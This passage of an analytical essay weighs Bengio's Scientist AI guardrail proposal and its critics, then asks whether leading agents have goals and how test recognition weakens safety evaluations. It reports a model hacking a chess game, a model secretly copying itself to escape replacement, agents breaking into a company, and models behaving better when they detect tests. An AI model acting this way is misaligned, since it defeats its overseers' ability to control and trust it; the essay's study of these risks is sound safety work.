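The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each user. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because one flaw could cause them all. If the predictor had never learned to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, it might misjudge every one of those turns.

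A small R is not enough by itself. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares dangerous predictors to winning strategies in Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding a winning strategy. Yet programs have beaten the world's best Go players since 2016. Winning strategies were just as rare before training, but training rewarded wins, so C was enormous. The argument for Scientist AI therefore rests mainly on C. Consequence-invariant training does not reward harm or anything that leads to it, which is a good reason to expect a much smaller C than in Go, but nobody has measured it.

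Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that once C has a limit, the theorem follows by simple algebra. They also assume that nobody has chosen the starting view or the data to steer events in a particular direction, and that the predictor will understand plain factual statements on subjects where it has seen almost only claims. Even a perfect predictor has to be safe behind the guardrail, and checking its answers one by one does not establish that. When α is 1, ten answers that each double the odds of harm would all pass, but together they could multiply the odds by 1,024.

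LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary published with the paper in July, lists three things the argument does not cover by itself: deliberate misuse by people, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agents built on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes bring back the problem of unforeseen cases, because an honest predictor may give a new hazard a low probability if the data contain no sign of it. Ideally, the predictor would be uncertain about unfamiliar questions and the guardrail would withhold its answers. But Bengio and colleagues note that withholding answers is cautious only where doing nothing is safe, and doing nothing would not be safe for the man in the hall.

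### The critics and Bengio's replies

In his April 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin reports complaints that Scientist AI would be less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that it can use the same text, neural networks and computing methods as existing systems, so it should not cost much more to train. An early version could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents while LawZero develops the rest, and it would be a more independent check than some companies have now. Wiblin mentions that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and Bengio compares a dishonest monitor to a prison guard who can be corrupted.

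The reply about cost is only partly convincing. The mathematical guarantees hold only if developers train the system from scratch, and Bengio accepts that LawZero cannot afford a full-size version. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and was negotiating with governments for more.

A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then have a program carry out the most promising one. Bengio plans to do this himself, while also asking the predictor how likely each action is to cause harm. The danger is that a search for effective actions will also find harmful ones that the predictor mistakenly judges safe. If it wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, a search through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. Bengio proposes having the predictor estimate its own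 uncertainty, and training the agent not to exploit cases where those estimates are poor. This might work, but the July theorem does not cover it. If customers insist on agents, as Gwern expected, they will most want the part of Bengio's plan that has the least support so far.

Another objection is that a system that cannot experiment will learn less than one that can. Bengio answers that it could learn from records of what other agents did. He adds that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reveal, and that people or a supervised agent could then run it. He thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems because it would have to reason in explicit steps. Wiblin is sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing more in the approach if that were true. Bengio replies that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies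 focused on small changes to their current systems.

It is harder to be sure that the predictor's answers express everything it has learned, and Bengio and colleagues accept that some information could never appear in any statement. Bengio argues that, given enough data and computing power, people could still trust its confident answers and treat "I don't know" as a reason for caution. But he can't completely rule out that the meaning of its statements will drift. If "this will hurt someone" came to mean something slightly different inside the system, its answers could be consistent and still mislead people. He suggests testing for this by comparing its use of language with that of an ordinary language model.

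*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would have the same kinds of alignment failures as agents. For example, a system able to model the world might also model itself, and a consistent bias in its predictions could then push events in one direction, much as a goal would. Bengio and colleagues can reply that such a bias moves the predictor away from its target, so training penalises it. That is true of large biases, but training might barely penalise a small one that matters only in a few important cases. Whether such biases are rare enough is again a question about C and R.

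No experiment has yet settled these disputes. The July paper specifies what the data-rewriting program must achieve but does not provide a finished one, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those that fit the target equally well. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero also plans to train small models from scratch and to retrain existing large ones. Retraining would give up the mathematical guarantee but could show whether the method makes a model more honest.

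### Whether today's leading systems have goals

The argument that a system is safer because it has no goals applies well to a weather model. ECMWF trained the AIFS to match past weather, and that training doesn't reward it for persuading people to do anything. The argument applies much less well to the leading AI agents. LawZero treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system can do in the world), each of which comes in degrees. Companies have been increasing all three by training models to complete long tasks and giving them access to files, websites and other programs.

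Bengio defines agency as achieving goals robustly, despite chance and even opposition. Some systems already have a good deal of agency by that standard. In one experiment he describes, a model that was losing at chess hacked the computer to win. In another, a model that learned it was about to be replaced secretly copied its code to the system where its successor would run. Researchers set up these situations, so the experiments do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

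The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. OpenAI's report describes how the agents worked together and overcame obstacles. Their behavior is difficult to explain without mentioning goals, though nothing about it suggests that they felt anything.

Language models may behave as they do only because they imitate the agents they have read about, but this makes little difference to anyone who relies on them, since a model imitating a hacker can still break into a company's servers. Most of a chatbot's errors, such as a wrong date for a battle, are probably not aimed at anyone, and users can check for them in the ordinary way. But users can infer little from a record of accurate dates about what an agent will do when its task and its instructions conflict.

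### Systems that can recognise a test

A machine without a mind can still behave differently in a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software served its designers' goals and had none of its own. Repeating the laboratory tests would have given the same false result, and researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

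AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that in one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. They also found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised a test. Some of the good behaviour that testers saw may therefore have depended on the models recognising the test.

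A clean test record is weaker evidence if the system can recognise tests. Suppose a system fails in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of tests, it will fail only 0.01 × (1 − r) of all tests. By the formula for a clean test, 299 tests without a failure would normally be enough to show a failure rate below one in 100. The tester now needs about 1/(1 − r) times as many, which is 376 if r is 20.6 per cent and 2,995 if r is 90 per cent. If the system recognises every test, no number is enough.

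The increase from 299 to 376 may be too small, because the 20.6 per cent includes only cases in which the model put its awareness into words. The true share, r, could be higher, and a tester who does not know it cannot correct for it. Nor can the tester use the test record to distinguish a system that never fails from one that recognises every test and behaves well for that reason.

Making tests more realistic helps, but it may not remove every clue that a model is being tested. LawZero's researchers altered language models' internal activity while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence was affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of these kinds of alteration in training, so a model might recognise training even if nothing in the text reveals it.

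Testers can also collect evidence from real use, as the researchers did with the diesel cars. A firm that wants to know how an agent handles payments could review a random sample of last month's, including small ones that nobody normally checks. This works for mistakes that are common and leave a trace. It is a poor way to find out whether an agent would empty the account given the chance, because the firm would learn the answer only after the money had gone. To test that safely, the firm has to use a dummy account, which the agent might recognise by its lack of payment history.
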